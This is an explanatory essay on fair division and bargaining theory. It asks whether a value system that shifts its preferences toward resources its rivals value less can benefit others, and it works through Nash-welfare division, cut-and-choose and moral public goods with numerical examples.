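# Shifting values toward uncontested resources as a form of cooperation

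## What does it mean for a value system to move toward uncontested resources?

A value system moves toward uncontested resources when it comes to want things its rivals care little about. A value system can be a person, a group, an ideology or any other agent, and it differs from the other parties in what it wants done with resources. The idea builds on fair division theory, the branch of economics and mathematics that studies how parties with different tastes should share something they all have a claim to. The largest conceivable case is the division of outer space, where rival value systems might divide whole galaxies among themselves.

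Suppose two value systems, A and B, divide a near region and a far region of space. Each distributes a total worth of 1 over the two regions, and both have the valuation (0.6, 0.4), with the near region first. Because their valuations are identical, no trade can benefit both. Any space that passes from A to B lowers A's utility (the worth of its share by its own valuation) by exactly as much as it raises B's, so their utilities add up to 1 however they divide the space.

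Now suppose that A could come to value the regions (0.4, 0.6) instead. A would really care more about the far region than the near one, while B's values stayed the same. Would A, B, both or neither gain from this change? A's gain could be measured by the values it held before the change or by those it holds afterwards.

An uncontested resource is one that no other party values appreciably. The far region in this example does not strictly qualify, because B values it at 0.4. A has only moved toward the less contested of two resources; the pure case would be a third region that B values at zero. In both cases, the change counts as a cooperative shift if it leaves the other parties no worse off and at least one party better off. A change of values is adversarial if it gets a party more of what it originally valued at the others' expense.

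### The division problem

The resources here are divisible, so a party can take any fraction of a region. Valuations are additive, so a share is worth the sum of its parts, and three-quarters of a region is worth three-quarters as much as the whole. Additive valuations can't express that a right shoe is worthless without the left one, an example from Halpern, Psomas and colleagues (2020), in *Fair Division with Binary Valuations*. But additive valuations are easy to state, and people use them. Bogomolnaia, Moulin and colleagues (2017), in *Competitive division of a mixed manna*, report that tens of thousands of visitors have used websites such as Spliddit, where each party distributes 100 points over the items in dispute.

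A division among n parties is proportional if each party gets at least 1/n of the total worth by its own valuation, which for A and B means at least 0.5 each. A division is envy-free if no party prefers another's share to its own, a test that Thomson (2007), in *Fair Allocation Rules*, traces to work by Foley in 1967. Every envy-free division is also proportional, because a party that values its own share at least as highly as every other share must hold at least 1/n of the total. The two criteria are equivalent for two parties, but with three or more, a proportional division can still leave envy. For example, one of three parties could hold a share it values at 0.35, more than a third, and envy another party whose share it values at 0.6.

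A division is Pareto-efficient if no change to it would benefit one party without harming another. A fair division can still be inefficient. If one party cared only about the near region and the other only about the far one, they could split both regions equally and not envy each other, yet each would get only half of the region it cares about when it could have had all of it.

Finally, the Nash-welfare division maximises the product of the parties' utilities. This favours balance, because 0.5 times 0.5 is 0.25, while 0.9 times 0.1 is only 0.09. The rule comes from John Nash's 1950 bargaining theory. Garg, Tao and Végh (2024) explain in *Approximating Competitive Equilibrium by Nash Welfare* that it is Nash's bargaining solution when failure to agree would leave every party with nothing.

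The joint surplus is the sum of the parties' utilities minus 1, the sum that identical valuations would give. Unlike the Nash-welfare division, it depends on the scale of the valuations. Doubling every number in A's valuation would raise the sum of utilities, but the same division would still have the highest product of utilities, because every product would double. Fixing each party's total worth at 1 is a convention that gives every value system the same weight without measuring how much each party cares.

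### The equal-budget market

With additive valuations, maximising Nash welfare, the product of the parties' utilities, rules out envy because the resulting division matches the outcome of a market in which every party has the same amount of money to spend. Garg and colleagues credit the market equivalence to a 1959 paper by Eisenberg and Gale.

Suppose the parties have reached the division with the highest product. Then moving a small amount of a resource from one party to another cannot raise the product. If a party has utility U and values the whole resource at v, a small amount of it is worth a proportion of that party's utility that depends on v/U. Any party that holds some of the resource must therefore have the highest v/U of all the parties, since otherwise transferring some to a party with a higher v/U would raise the product. We call this highest v/U the resource's price.

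Everything a party holds therefore gives it the same worth per unit of price, namely U, and nothing else on sale would give it more. The prices of everything it holds add up to U divided by U, which is 1. Each party has therefore spent a budget of exactly 1 on the best share that budget can buy.

The division is envy-free because all the shares cost the same, so each party could have bought any other party's share but would have been no better off with it. The division is also efficient. If another division made one party better off and none worse off, that party's new share would have to cost more than 1, or the party would have bought it already. Every other party's new share would have to cost at least 1. The new shares would then cost more in total than all the resources, which is impossible.

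In the example, while A and B both hold (0.6, 0.4), the near region costs 1.2 and the far region 0.8. Each party can buy half of both regions, or A can spend its whole budget on five-sixths of the near region and leave the rest to B. Either way, each party ends with a utility of 0.5. Bogomolnaia and colleagues note that when all the items are goods, the utilities in the equal-budget market are unique, even where, as here, more than one physical division produces them. A given change in values therefore has only one possible effect on each party's utility.

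The match between the market outcome and the division that maximizes the product of utilities depends on valuations being additive, or at least close to additive. The two can differ if a value system wants one flourishing galaxy badly and a second one much less. Garg and colleagues prove that, with diminishing returns of this kind and equal budgets, each party still values its Nash-welfare share at least half as much as any other party's share. This guarantee is much weaker than freedom from envy. When resources are indivisible, envy can be unavoidable even with additive valuations, as when two parties both want a single ring.

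### Misreporting, trading and changing

Someone who sees A take mostly far resources and leave the near ones to B could explain this in three ways. A may have lied about what it wants, struck a bargain, or changed what it values.

A party that misreports announces one valuation and keeps another. Halpern and colleagues, who study indivisible goods, point out that parties can gain by doing this under the Nash-welfare rule. They add that with additive valuations, the only rule that is both efficient and proof against lying is serial dictatorship, which few would call fair because the parties pick in a fixed order and the first takes whatever it likes. However, Bogomolnaia and colleagues observe that under the equal-budget market, a party that understates its interest in something it was not going to receive anyway changes nothing for itself or anyone else.

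The division depends only on the valuations the parties announce, so the resulting shares are the same whether A falsely announces (0.4, 0.6) or truly comes to hold those values and announces them. The share A receives is therefore worth the same in both cases when judged by A's original values. The cases differ in how A values its share afterwards.

Trade does not change anyone's values. *Moral Trade* (Ord, 2015), the standard treatment, opens with an example of two friends. Victoria is a vegetarian because of the suffering of farmed animals. Paul gives 10 percent of his income to fight global poverty and eats meat because it is convenient. They agree that Victoria will give 1 percent of her income to poverty relief if Paul becomes a vegetarian, and that either can end the deal at any time. Paul still believes that animals do not matter morally. Victoria, who used to give about $100 a year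 to poverty charities, would not have given 1 percent of her income for the sake of the poor alone. Yet each thinks the world is better because of the deal.

Ord defines moral trade as trade made possible by differences in the parties' moral views. Victoria and Paul could trade because their views differed. A and B both hold (0.6, 0.4), so under additive valuations no exchange can help them both. Unlike moral trade, which relies on an existing difference, a change in A's values would create one.

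A trade can change people's values over time. Ord borrows Aristotle's idea that people become just by doing just things, and suggests that someone who gives up meat as part of a bargain may grow more compassionate toward animals. If Paul came to care about animals in this way, he would want more of what Victoria wants, and the two of them would have less to trade.

One way to tell a real change of values from a lie or a trade is to imagine A alone with both regions, free to take one of them, with no rule to satisfy and no partner to repay. A would take the near region if it had lied or traded, and the far one if its values had really changed. In practice this may be hard to establish, even for A. Ord describes a similar difficulty for trade, where Victoria has to trust that Paul would not have become a vegetarian anyway, and Paul may not know either.

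### Original and adopted values

B's values stay fixed, so it is clear how to judge B's share. A's share can be judged by its original values, (0.6, 0.4), or its adopted values, (0.4, 0.6), and the same share can be worth quite different amounts under each. Suppose A receives exactly the whole far region. Compared with the 0.5 that A could have had without changing, that is a loss by its original values, which put the region at 0.4, and a gain by its adopted values, which put it at 0.6.

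The joint surplus includes A's utility, so it also depends on whether that utility is measured by A's original values or its adopted ones. Neither measure is obviously right. A holds its original values when it decides whether to change, so they are the natural guide to whether it has a reason to do so, but it will live with the adopted values afterward. Whether a shift is worthwhile often depends on which values are used, so a claim that A "gains" is incomplete without specifying them.

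### Where the idea comes from

No published work seems to directly recommend that a value system cooperate with its rivals by deliberately changing what it wants to things they do not want. The idea could well exist under another name, because the literatures it draws on are scattered and do not cite each other much.

Fair division and bargaining theory provide rules for dividing resources, but they nearly always take the parties' preferences as given, as does most writing on why it is good for people to value different things. *The Intrinsic Value of Diversity* (2026), a blog post, reports an argument by the philosophers Olivia Bailey and Thi Nguyen that a society achieves more when its members care intensely about different goals. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity*, an April 2026 essay on how widely power should be spread after rapid progress in AI, distinguishes values that compete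 for the same cosmic resources from values that do not. Both discuss which mix of values a society should have, but neither recommends that a party change its own values to make room for those of others.

Economists have asked what preferences an agent would choose to have. *Strategic Choice of Preferences* cites a 1987 article in which Robert Frank asked whether a self-interested person would want a conscience. Heifetz, Segev and Talley, in *Market design with endogenous preferences*, model how bargaining leads negotiators to perceive their own valuations differently than they would elsewhere. Unlike fair division, this work allows preferences to change, but the parties don't move apart for each other's benefit. One bargaining model, in *Almost-Nash Sequential Bargaining* (2023), does include a cooperative change of preferences, but its unselfish agents shift their preferred outcomes toward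 each other.

The closest existing work is probably *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025). In its example, an arborist and a baker both claim a rare orange. At first each sees only a fruit to split or fight over. On reflection, the arborist finds that she wants the seeds and the baker that he wants the rind, so both can have nearly everything they care about. The paper proves a general version for Nash bargaining: if two parties think in more detail about what they value, and there is some chance that they will weight the parts differently, both can expect to do strictly better. The expected gain grows as their weights diverge.

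That looks very much like the benefit A might hope for, but in a sense the arborist always wanted the seeds, because she has only spelled out a commitment she already had. London and Mohseni explicitly distinguish such cases from the transformation of preferences that philosophers such as Edna Ullmann-Margalit, L. A. Paul and Richard Pettigrew have written about. The theorem has the same limit, because it assumes that a party's present valuation of an option equals the valuation it expects to have after reflection. A violates this assumption, since it values the near region at 0.6 now and plans to value it at 0.4.

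## When do differences in values help a fair division, and when do shared values do better?

A and B have identical valuations, which leaves them nothing to trade, while London and Mohseni's arborist and baker can both have nearly everything they want. Most groups fall somewhere between these two pairs. How well a group can do depends on how much its members' valuations differ, and mathematicians have measured this effect for parties with fixed values.

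In 1961 Lester Dubins and Edwin Spanier published a theorem that a cake can be divided among n people so that each person values their piece at more than 1/n of the whole, unless all n value the cake in exactly the same way. Elton, Hill and Kertz (1986), in *Optimal-Partitioning Inequalities for Nonatomic Probability Measures*, write that Urbanik had apparently proved this earlier, under the slightly narrower assumption that the people agree on which parts of the cake are worthless. The theorem applies only to resources that the parties can cut as finely as they like.

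Differences in values can help everyone even when only one party differs from the rest. Suppose A and B weight the near and far regions (0.6, 0.4) and a third value system, C, weights them (0.4, 0.6). If each takes a third of both regions, each has a utility of 0.333. C can trade some of its near region for some of B's far region, and both gain. They can then give a little of that gain to A, who could not gain by trading with B because their values are the same. The division that maximizes the lowest utility gives C five-eighths of the far region and splits everything else equally between A and B, which leaves all three with 0.375.

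### How much a given difference is worth

Elton and colleagues calculate how large the gain can be. They take the highest value that any party gives each part of the resources and add these values to get M. For the valuations (0.8, 0.2) and (0.3, 0.7), the highest values are 0.8 for the near region and 0.7 for the far one, so M is 1.5. No division can produce a larger sum of utilities than M, because M is the sum when each part goes to whoever values it most. The largest possible joint surplus is therefore M − 1, which is 0.5 here.

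Let v* be the best guaranteed minimum, the highest utility that some division can give to every party at once. The theorem states that

1/(n − M + 1) ≤ v* ≤ M/n

and Elton and colleagues prove that no one can improve on either bound knowing only n and M. If all the valuations are identical, M is 1 and both bounds equal 1/n. If every party wants something that no other party values, M is n and both bounds equal 1, so everyone can have everything it wants.

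The utilities cannot add up to more than M, so the smallest cannot exceed M/n, which is the upper bound. The lower bound is harder to prove in general, but the proof is short for two parties. Suppose each party first gets whatever it values more than the other does. Let A's utility be a and B's be b, with a ≥ b and a + b = M. A then hands over a fraction t of its share, which leaves A with a(1 − t). B values A's original share at 1 − b, so B has b + t(1 − b). Their utilities are equal when t = (a − b)/(1 + a − b), and each is then a/(1 + a − b). Some algebra shows that this is at least 1/(3 − M), the lower bound for two parties.

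With (0.8, 0.2) and (0.3, 0.7), the bounds are 0.667 and 0.75. A starts with the near region, worth 0.8 to it, and B with the far region, worth 0.7. A gives up one-eleventh of the near region, and both end with about 0.727, which is v*. Other pairs of valuations with the same M reach the two bounds exactly:

| A's valuation | B's valuation | M | v* | Utilities of A and B under the Nash-welfare division |
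|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) | 1.5 | 0.667 | 1 and 0.5 |
| (0.8, 0.2) | (0.3, 0.7) | 1.5 | 0.727 | 0.8 and 0.7 |
| (0.75, 0.25) | (0.25, 0.75) | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 and 0.75 |

The last column shows a limit of the Dubins and Spanier theorem. The theorem proves that some division gives everyone more than 1/n, but a fair rule may produce a different one. The Nash-welfare division produces the full joint surplus of 0.5 in every row. When A wants only the near region and B values both regions equally, all the surplus goes to A. B gets 0.5, the same as it would have had if A had shared its values.

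In large groups the two bounds can be very far apart. If 100 value systems have an M of 50, the lower bound is 1/51, or about 0.02, and the upper bound is 0.5. The lower bound is reached when 51 of the parties want the same region and nothing else, while each of the other 49 wants a region that nobody else values. M is then 49 + 1 = 50. The 51 have to split a single region, and the others cannot help them because they have nothing that the 51 want. The upper bound is reached when the parties form 50 pairs and each pair wants only a region of its own. M is again 50, but everyone gets half of what they want. How much the worst-off party gets depends on how many others want the same thing, and a high M does not protect it if the differences lie elsewhere in the group.

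Hill (1987) proved a related bound based on the overlap between the valuations. Let m be the total, over all resources, of the lowest value that any party gives each part. Some division then gives everyone at least 1/(n − 1 + m). If no resource has value for all n parties, m is 0 and the bound is 1/(n − 1), which would be an equal share if there were one fewer party. With two parties, M and m always add up to 2, so the two bounds are equal, but with three or more they can differ. Suppose three parties divide three regions, and each party values a different pair of regions at 0.5 apiece. Then m is 0 and Hill's bound is 0.5, which the parties can achieve by each taking one region they value. M is 1.5, so the bound of Elton and colleagues is only 0.4. In the group of 100 where 51 parties want the same region, Hill's bound is the weaker one, at 1/99.

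The amount of difference also depends on how finely the parties describe the resources. Elton and colleagues prove that replacing each party's valuation within a region with its average there never raises v*. Two parties that both hold (0.6, 0.4) can still gain from trade if they value different parts of the near region. If A's 0.6 lies entirely in the inner half and B's entirely in the outer half, M is 1.6, compared with 1 when calculated from the regional totals. Each party can then have 0.8 by taking the half it wants and half of the far region. The arborist and the baker gained in the same way.

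### Comparing a party with its own copies

Economists have a fairness test based on the same idea, called the identical-preferences lower bound. It requires a fair division to leave each party at least as well off as it would be if everyone else had exactly its preferences and the resources were divided efficiently, with equals treated equally. Thomson credits the test to Louis Gevers and Hervé Moulin, who called it the unanimity lower bound.

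With additive valuations, n copies of a party would each get 1/n of the total value, so the test is the same as proportionality, and every envy-free division passes it. The thought experiment is still useful because it gives a reason for the 1/n threshold. When parties divide something for their separate use, copies of a party are the hardest to share with, because they want every part exactly as much as it does. Parties with different tastes are at least as easy to share with, so no party should get less than 1/n because the others differ from it.

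This reasoning can fail even for goods that only one party can use. Suppose there are two regions to divide, and A cares only about having one region intact, while B cares only about having at least half of each. Two copies of A would be fully satisfied with one region each, and two copies of B would be fully satisfied with half of each region. But A and B can't both be fully satisfied, because if A takes a whole region, B can't have half of it. Their different values create a conflict that neither would have with a copy of itself. Such preferences can't occur if valuations are additive.

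Production can have a similar effect. Thomson's survey states that all parties can have their identical-preferences level at once if returns to scale never increase, meaning that making more of something never reduces the inputs needed per unit. Suppose instead that A and B each have one unit of raw material, and making any product requires a factory that uses up half a unit. If both want the same product, they can build one factory and have 0.75 units of material left each. If they want different products, they need two factories and have 0.5 units left each. Each still consumes its own output, but they do better with a shared taste because they can share a factory.

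### When everyone enjoys the same thing

A public good is one that everyone can enjoy at once without using it up, such as a scientific discovery or the survival of a species. Moulin reversed his test for these goods. The identical-preferences upper bound, which Thomson dates to a 1992 article, requires that no party do better than it would among copies of itself. With public goods, a party does best among copies because they want the same goods in the same amounts and will help pay for them.

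Suppose A and B each have one unit of resources. A unit is worth 1 to its owner if spent privately. If spent on a shared project, it is worth 0.6 to everyone who values the project. If both spend privately, each gets 1. If both value the project and spend their units on it, each gets 0.6 from each unit, for a total of 1.2.

Now suppose A's values shift to something that only A wants. A spends its unit on that and gets 1 by its adopted values. Funding the project alone would give B only 0.6, so B goes back to private spending and gets 1. A no longer competes with B for anything, but B is worse off than before, so this is not a cooperative shift under the definition used so far. If there are several other parties, they may not all fare alike. Thomson (1999), in *Welfare-domination under preference-replacement*, surveys the requirement that a change in one party's preferences should move everyone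 else's welfare in the same direction.

The upper bound is a principle of fairness, and parties can break it. Suppose B valued the project at 2 per unit instead of 0.6. B would then fund it alone. A could keep its own unit and still benefit from B's project, which would give A 1 + 0.6 = 1.6. If B had been a copy of A, A would have had 1.2, so A gains from the difference in values, but only by leaving B to fund the project alone. To come down to 1.2, A would have to put its whole unit into the project, which would raise B from 2 to 4.

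Maniquet and Sprumont (2005), in *Welfare egalitarianism in non-rival environments*, make this ceiling part of a theory of justice for goods that one person can use without leaving less for others. Their principles for ranking outcomes favour reducing the welfare of anyone above the ceiling and raising the welfare of anyone below what they could achieve alone. In the example with 0.6 for both parties, that floor is 1 and the ceiling is 1.2. Everything A and B can gain from living together without one exploiting the other comes from their agreement about the project.

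### Moral public goods

The two-party example assumes that the parties value the shared project almost as much as their private aims. With enough parties, a much weaker common interest is sufficient. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) uses this point in an argument about the distant future. A moral public good is something that many people want to exist for moral reasons, such as an end to factory farming. Forethought takes the term from Paul Christiano and says that, as far as it knows, the idea goes back to Milton Friedman.

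In *Moral public goods*, Christiano (writing as paulfchristiano) imagined a kingdom with a thousand nobles and a million peasants. Each noble earns as much as 10,000 peasants and cares as much about himself as about all the peasants together. Welfare is logarithmic in income, so a coin is worth 10,000 times as much to a peasant as to a noble. But a noble cares a million times less about any one peasant than about himself, so by his own values a coin given away is worth only a hundredth of a coin kept, and he gives nothing. But a tax of one coin on every noble sends a thousand coins to the peasants, which by each noble's values is worth ten times the coin he pays.

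Forethought moves the example to space, where a million people each own a distant galaxy. They can fill their galaxies with simulations of themselves, which nobody else values, or with "consensium", Forethought's name for something everyone values, perhaps civilisations of happy people. Each person values simulations of themselves a thousand times as much as the same quantity of consensium, so without an agreement everyone builds simulations. If they all agree to produce consensium instead, each gets a million times as much of something they value a thousandth as much, which makes them a thousand times better off.

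A more detailed model adds ordinary consumption. Each person's utility is √x + 0.025y + (5 × 10⁻¹²)g, where x is spending on basic goods for that person, y is spending on simulations of that person, and g is everyone's total spending on consensium. There are 10 billion people with $100 trillion between them, or $10,000 each. Forethought compares three ways of organising them:

| Who decides | Basic goods | Simulations of oneself | Consensium |
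|---|---|---|---|
| One ruler with all the wealth | $400 | the rest of the $100 trillion | $0 |
| 10 billion people acting separately | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 |
| 10 billion people acting together | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion |

The results depend on what one more dollar is worth in each use. A dollar spent on simulations is always worth 0.025. A dollar spent on basic goods is worth more than that only until a person has spent $400 on them, so a person acting alone stops there and spends the rest on simulations. A dollar that one person alone spends on consensium is worth only five trillionths, so nobody acting alone buys any. But when all 10 billion people agree to spend a dollar on it, each of them gets $10 billion of consensium, worth 0.05. That is twice what a dollar spent on simulations is worth, and more than a dollar spent on basic goods is worth after the first $100.

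Spending on consensium therefore goes from nothing to 99 percent of all wealth. Each person's utility grows much less, from 260 when acting alone (20 from basic goods and 240 from simulations) to 505 under the agreement (10 from basic goods and 495 from consensium). Because each person values simulations 5 billion times as much as consensium, the agreement would not be worth making in a group of only 4 billion people. Forethought considers ratios of a few thousand or a few million quite plausible and ratios of a few billion somewhat plausible.

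These results assume that twice as many simulations, or twice as much consensium, is twice as good. Forethought thinks this is plausible for very rich people, who will have satisfied their other desires, but it also tests other assumptions. If people spend a fixed fraction of their wealth on shared goods regardless of price, as many donors seem to do now, acting together makes no difference. If people value both kinds of good with diminishing returns, a single ruler may fund more of the shared good than many people acting separately, because one person's private desires are satisfied sooner than those of billions. In some versions, the ruler also spends more on it than the people would if they acted together. Among the preferences Forethought examined, coordination never reduced spending on shared goods, but spreading wealth more widely sometimes did.

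The largest practical obstacle is free-riding. Each person would prefer to keep building their own simulations while others pay for consensium. Forethought models an assurance contract, in which each signatory pays a dollar only if at least 90 percent of the population signs. With 1,000 people who value consensium 1 percent as much as their own simulations, the contract takes effect about a third of the time. With 100 million people who value it 0.001 percent as much, the chance falls to 0.001 percent, even though each signatory would get a benefit worth $900 for $1. Forethought therefore favours governments that can tax people to fund what they vote for.

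People can undermine a voluntary scheme for funding a shared good by changing their own values. If they expect someone to organise a deal among everyone who cares about the good, each has a reason to make themselves stop caring. The organiser will leave that person out, and the others will pay for a good that the person originally wanted. If everyone does this, nobody funds the good. The organiser could promise to include everyone who ever cared about it, but people might rush to change their values before anyone could make that promise.

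Forethought sees one way around free-riding, called evidential cooperation in large worlds. It assumes that the universe, or a multiverse, contains enormous numbers of agents who reason alike. An agent that treats its own choice as evidence about theirs cannot expect them to spend on consensium if it spends selfishly itself. Even a ruler with no one to trade with on Earth might therefore fund shared goods. The potential gain depends on the ratio of agents who share the ruler's general values to those who share its private ones, and Forethought's authors disagree about how large that ratio is.

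One reader of Christiano's *Moral public goods* raised an objection that also bears on Forethought's essay. The reader argued that people would try harder to coordinate if they really valued a world without extreme poverty for its own sake. On this view, donors mostly want to see themselves as good. That would be a serious problem for the argument, because people who place no weight on the shared good have nothing to coordinate on. But the inference is weak, because the contract model shows that people can fail to coordinate even when each of them would gain hundreds of times what they pay.

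Another reader complained that the example needs people who are charitable enough to support redistribution but not charitable enough to give on their own. That range is narrow in a small group, but it grows with the group's size. In a group of n people with linear preferences, it includes anyone who values private goods between 1 and n times as much as the shared good. For Christiano's nobles the range is 1 to 1,000, and they value private goods 100 times as much. In Forethought's detailed model the range is 1 to 10 billion. Another reply was that coercion is essential when states feed the hungry. Forethought largely agrees, since it doubts that voluntary contracts can replace taxes.

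It is harder to know whether people will share any ends. They now widely agree on the value of health, wealth and autonomy, but Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* points out that these are useful for almost any goal. Agreement on wealth in particular is a poor basis for a shared project, because two people who want it for different purposes will compete for it.

Shared values may also be narrow or bad. A nationalist who values benefits to the nation 100 times as much as consensium would gain more from a deal with a billion compatriots than from one with all 10 billion people. Forethought also mentions groups that might coordinate to punish wrongdoers excessively.

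### Different ends and different resources

Forethought's million galaxy owners each want simulations of a different person, and none cares about anyone else's. These differences don't help them in a division, because their goals all require the same matter and every galaxy is equally useful to all of them. Their valuations are therefore identical, so M is 1 and fair division can give each owner no more than a millionth of the total.

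A difference in values helps only if it makes the parties want different resources. Agreement on goals can help even if they want the same resources, provided that everyone values the result no matter who produces it. To compare the two effects, suppose all the resources together are worth 1 to each party if it has them to itself, and 0.6 to each party if they all go to a shared project. This is the earlier example with one unit each, on a different scale.

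If A and B want the same resources for different ends, a fair division gives them 0.5 each, and the shared project is better for both. If A values the two resources at (0.8, 0.2) and B values them at (0.3, 0.7), the Nash-welfare division gives them 0.8 and 0.7, and both should decline the project. If they want entirely separate resources, each gets 1, and a project could match that only if it were worth as much to them as their private ends. In a group of n parties that all want the same resources, each gets only 1/n, so even a project worth slightly more than 1/n to each is an improvement. As more parties compete for the same resources, they gain more from sharing a purpose, but they would also gain more from wanting different resources.

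Differences in values help a fair division when one party's use of a resource excludes another's, the parties can divide it without losing much of its worth, and different ends need different parts of it. Shared values do better for knowledge, protection from common dangers, outcomes that many value for moral reasons, and products with high fixed costs.

A could have abandoned the shared project without hurting B. B lost because A took its own unit of resources and spent it on a new private end. If A had instead come to want something that needs a different resource, one B has no use for, A could have left its unit behind. B would then have had two units to spend privately, worth 2, compared with the 1.2 it got when they shared the project.

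## How much does one value system's move add when two divide the resources?

B can gain when A stops wanting what B wants, but the size of the gain depends on how far A's values move and on the rule that divides the resources. Suppose A and B both start at (0.6, 0.4) again, and only A changes. Let a be the weight A gives to the near region, so A's valuation is (a, 1 − a). As A comes to care more about the far region, a falls from 0.6 toward 0.

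### The Nash-welfare division

As soon as a drops below 0.6, A cares more about the far region, relative to the near one, than B does. An efficient division therefore gives A near space only if A already has the whole far region. Suppose A has that region and a fraction s of the near one. A's utility is then 1 − a + as and B's is 0.6(1 − s), so the product is

0.6(1 − s)(1 − a + as).

A small increase in s changes this product by an amount proportional to 2a − 1 − 2as. The product peaks where that expression is zero, at s = 1 − 1/(2a). When a is 0.55, for example, A gets one-eleventh of the near region. A's share falls to zero at a = 0.5, and for any lower a, giving A near space would only reduce the product. A also keeps all of the far region, because each 1 percent of it that passed to B would reduce A's utility by 1 percent and raise B's by only two-thirds of a percent.

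| a | A's share | B's utility | A's utility by adopted values | A's utility by original values | Joint surplus (adopted values) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | any share worth 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.55 | far region and 1/11 of the near one | 0.545 | 0.5 | 0.455 | 0.045 |
| 0.5 | far region | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.4 | far region | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 0.1 | far region | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

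B gets the whole gain until a reaches 0.5. Up to that point, A's utility, measured by its adopted values, stays at 0.5. After that, the regions are fully separated and B can gain nothing more from A's move. If A specialises further, only A's own utility rises, and only when measured by its adopted values.

By A's original values, which are the same as B's, A's move produces no gain at any point, and the two utilities add up to 1 in every row. This doesn't settle whether A has reason to mind that loss once its values have changed.

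The equal-budget market shows why the gain goes to B first. As long as A holds space in both regions, each region must give A the same value per unit of price, so the prices must be in the same ratio as A's weights. The prices add up to 2, so the near region's price is 2a and the other's is 2(1 − a). At those prices, A's budget buys exactly half of what A values, however A spends it. B spends its whole budget on the near region, and as A gives that region less weight, its price falls from 1.2 to 1.1 when a is 0.55 and to 1 when a is 0.5, where B can afford the whole region.

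Below 0.5 the prices stop changing, because A is only losing interest in something it does not receive anyway. In *Dividing goods or bads under additive utilities*, Bogomolnaia, Moulin and colleagues (2016) criticize the Nash-welfare rule because it can leave one of n parties with exactly 1/n of the value it places on all the resources, while the others take all the gain. The table shows this at 0.55 and 0.5.

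When a is between 0.5 and 0.6, the rule also achieves slightly less than the possible gain. At 0.55, the general bound on gains from difference allows a joint surplus of 0.05, but the division yields only 0.045 because A keeps some near space that B values slightly more than A does.

### The starting point and the direction

How much B can gain depends on how unequally the two parties initially valued the regions. Suppose both start at (0.9, 0.1). As a falls from 0.9 to 0.5, B's utility rises from 0.5 to 0.9, while A's stays at 0.5 by its adopted values and drops to 0.1 by its original ones. If both start at (0.5, 0.5), B gains nothing from any move A makes, and the whole surplus goes to A. In general, if B gives the near region a weight b of at least 0.5, B can gain at most b − 0.5. Most of B's benefit comes from A giving up something both parties wanted badly.

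A could also create a difference by moving the other way, toward the region they both prefer. Suppose its valuation goes from (0.6, 0.4) to (0.8, 0.2). The Nash-welfare division then gives A five-sixths of the near region, which is worth 0.667 by its adopted values and still 0.5 by its original ones. B gets the rest of the near region and all of the far one, worth 0.5, the same as before. This time B holds space in both regions, so the prices follow B's weights, and B is the one limited to half the total value by those weights.

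A move of the same size toward the far region, to (0.4, 0.6), gives both parties 0.6. The joint surplus is slightly larger (0.2 rather than 0.167), but A does worse by both its adopted and its original values. A therefore has little selfish reason to choose the direction that helps B. Both moves make the parties differ by the same amount, but B gains only from the move toward the less contested region.

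### Envy-freeness does not settle who gains

The Nash-welfare division is one of many efficient divisions without envy, because neither party envies the other if each gets at least half the total value by its own values. When A holds (0.4, 0.6), these divisions vary widely. At one end, A gets the far region and a sixth of the near one, which gives A 0.667 and B 0.5. At the other, A gets only five-sixths of the far region, which gives A 0.5 and B 0.667.

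Cut-and-choose, the oldest method for two parties, can produce either extreme. One party cuts the resources into two pieces it values equally, and the other takes the piece it prefers. *Online Cake Cutting* (2011) reports that the 1982 United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea uses the method to divide the seabed for mining.

The near region is on the left, the far region is on the right, and one vertical cut divides the resources into two pieces. If A cuts, it needs both pieces to be worth 0.5 by the weights (0.4, 0.6), so it puts the near region and a sixth of the far region on the left. B takes the left piece, worth 0.667 to it, and A gets 0.5. If B cuts, it puts five-sixths of the near region on the left and everything else on the right. A takes the right piece, worth 0.667 to it, and B gets 0.5.

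Before A changed its values, both would have had 0.5 whoever cut. The change therefore benefits only B if A cuts and only A if B cuts. Measured by A's original values, A's share is still 0.5 if B cuts, because the two pieces are equal by those values too, but it is only 0.333 if A cuts.

These results assume that the cutter does not know what the chooser wants. Brams (2006) points out in *Better Ways to Cut a Cake* that such a cutter gets exactly half, while the chooser can generally get more. *Cake Cutting Mechanisms* (2012) describes how an informed cutter can reverse this by making one piece only slightly better for the chooser and keeping the other, which the cutter values at much more than half.

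If A knew B's valuation, it could put just over five-sixths of the near region in the left piece. B would take that piece, which it values at slightly more than 0.5, leaving A the right piece, which A values at nearly 0.667. But if A were wrong about B and B took the right piece, A would get only about 0.333. So who gains from A's move can depend on whether A knows that B did not move too.

Other rules share the gain more evenly. Brams proposes a surplus procedure, which first gives each party half of its total worth and then divides what remains so that each gets the same proportion of it by its own valuation. The egalitarian rule gives both parties the same utility, as high as possible. At (0.4, 0.6), both of these rules agree with the Nash-welfare division and give each party 0.6. They differ if A moves further, to (0.1, 0.9):

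| Rule | B's utility | A's utility by adopted values | A's utility by original values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash-welfare division | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Surplus procedure | 0.667 | 0.75 | 0.333 |
| Egalitarian rule | 0.692 | 0.692 | 0.308 |
| Cut-and-choose, A cuts | 0.778 | 0.5 | 0.222 |
| Cut-and-choose, B cuts | 0.5 | 0.917 | 0.5 |

Under the egalitarian rule, B keeps gaining as A specialises, because A has to give B a growing share of the far region to keep their utilities equal. At (0.1, 0.9), A is left with only 77 percent of the region it has come to care about.

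There are still reasons to prefer the Nash-welfare rule. Bogomolnaia and colleagues show that the egalitarian rule always gives every party strictly more than 1/n when an equal split would be inefficient, but that with three or more parties, adding goods can leave someone worse off. Segal-Halevi and Sziklai (2015), in *Monotonicity and Competitive Equilibrium in Cake-cutting*, compare a large family of rules that maximise a sum of some function of the parties' utilities. They prove that the Nash-welfare rule is the only one that guarantees everyone at least 1/n, determines each party's utility uniquely and never makes anyone worse off when the resources grow.

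Another argument for the Nash-welfare rule is weaker with only two parties. *On the Fairness of Additive Welfarist Rules* (Celine, Suksompong and Yuen, 2025) studies a relaxed test for indivisible goods, under which a party may envy another only if removing one item from the other's share would end the envy. When every party assigns the same total value to the goods, the Nash-welfare rule is the only additive welfarist rule that always passes with three or more parties, but other such rules also pass with two.

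### A partial move can hurt the chooser

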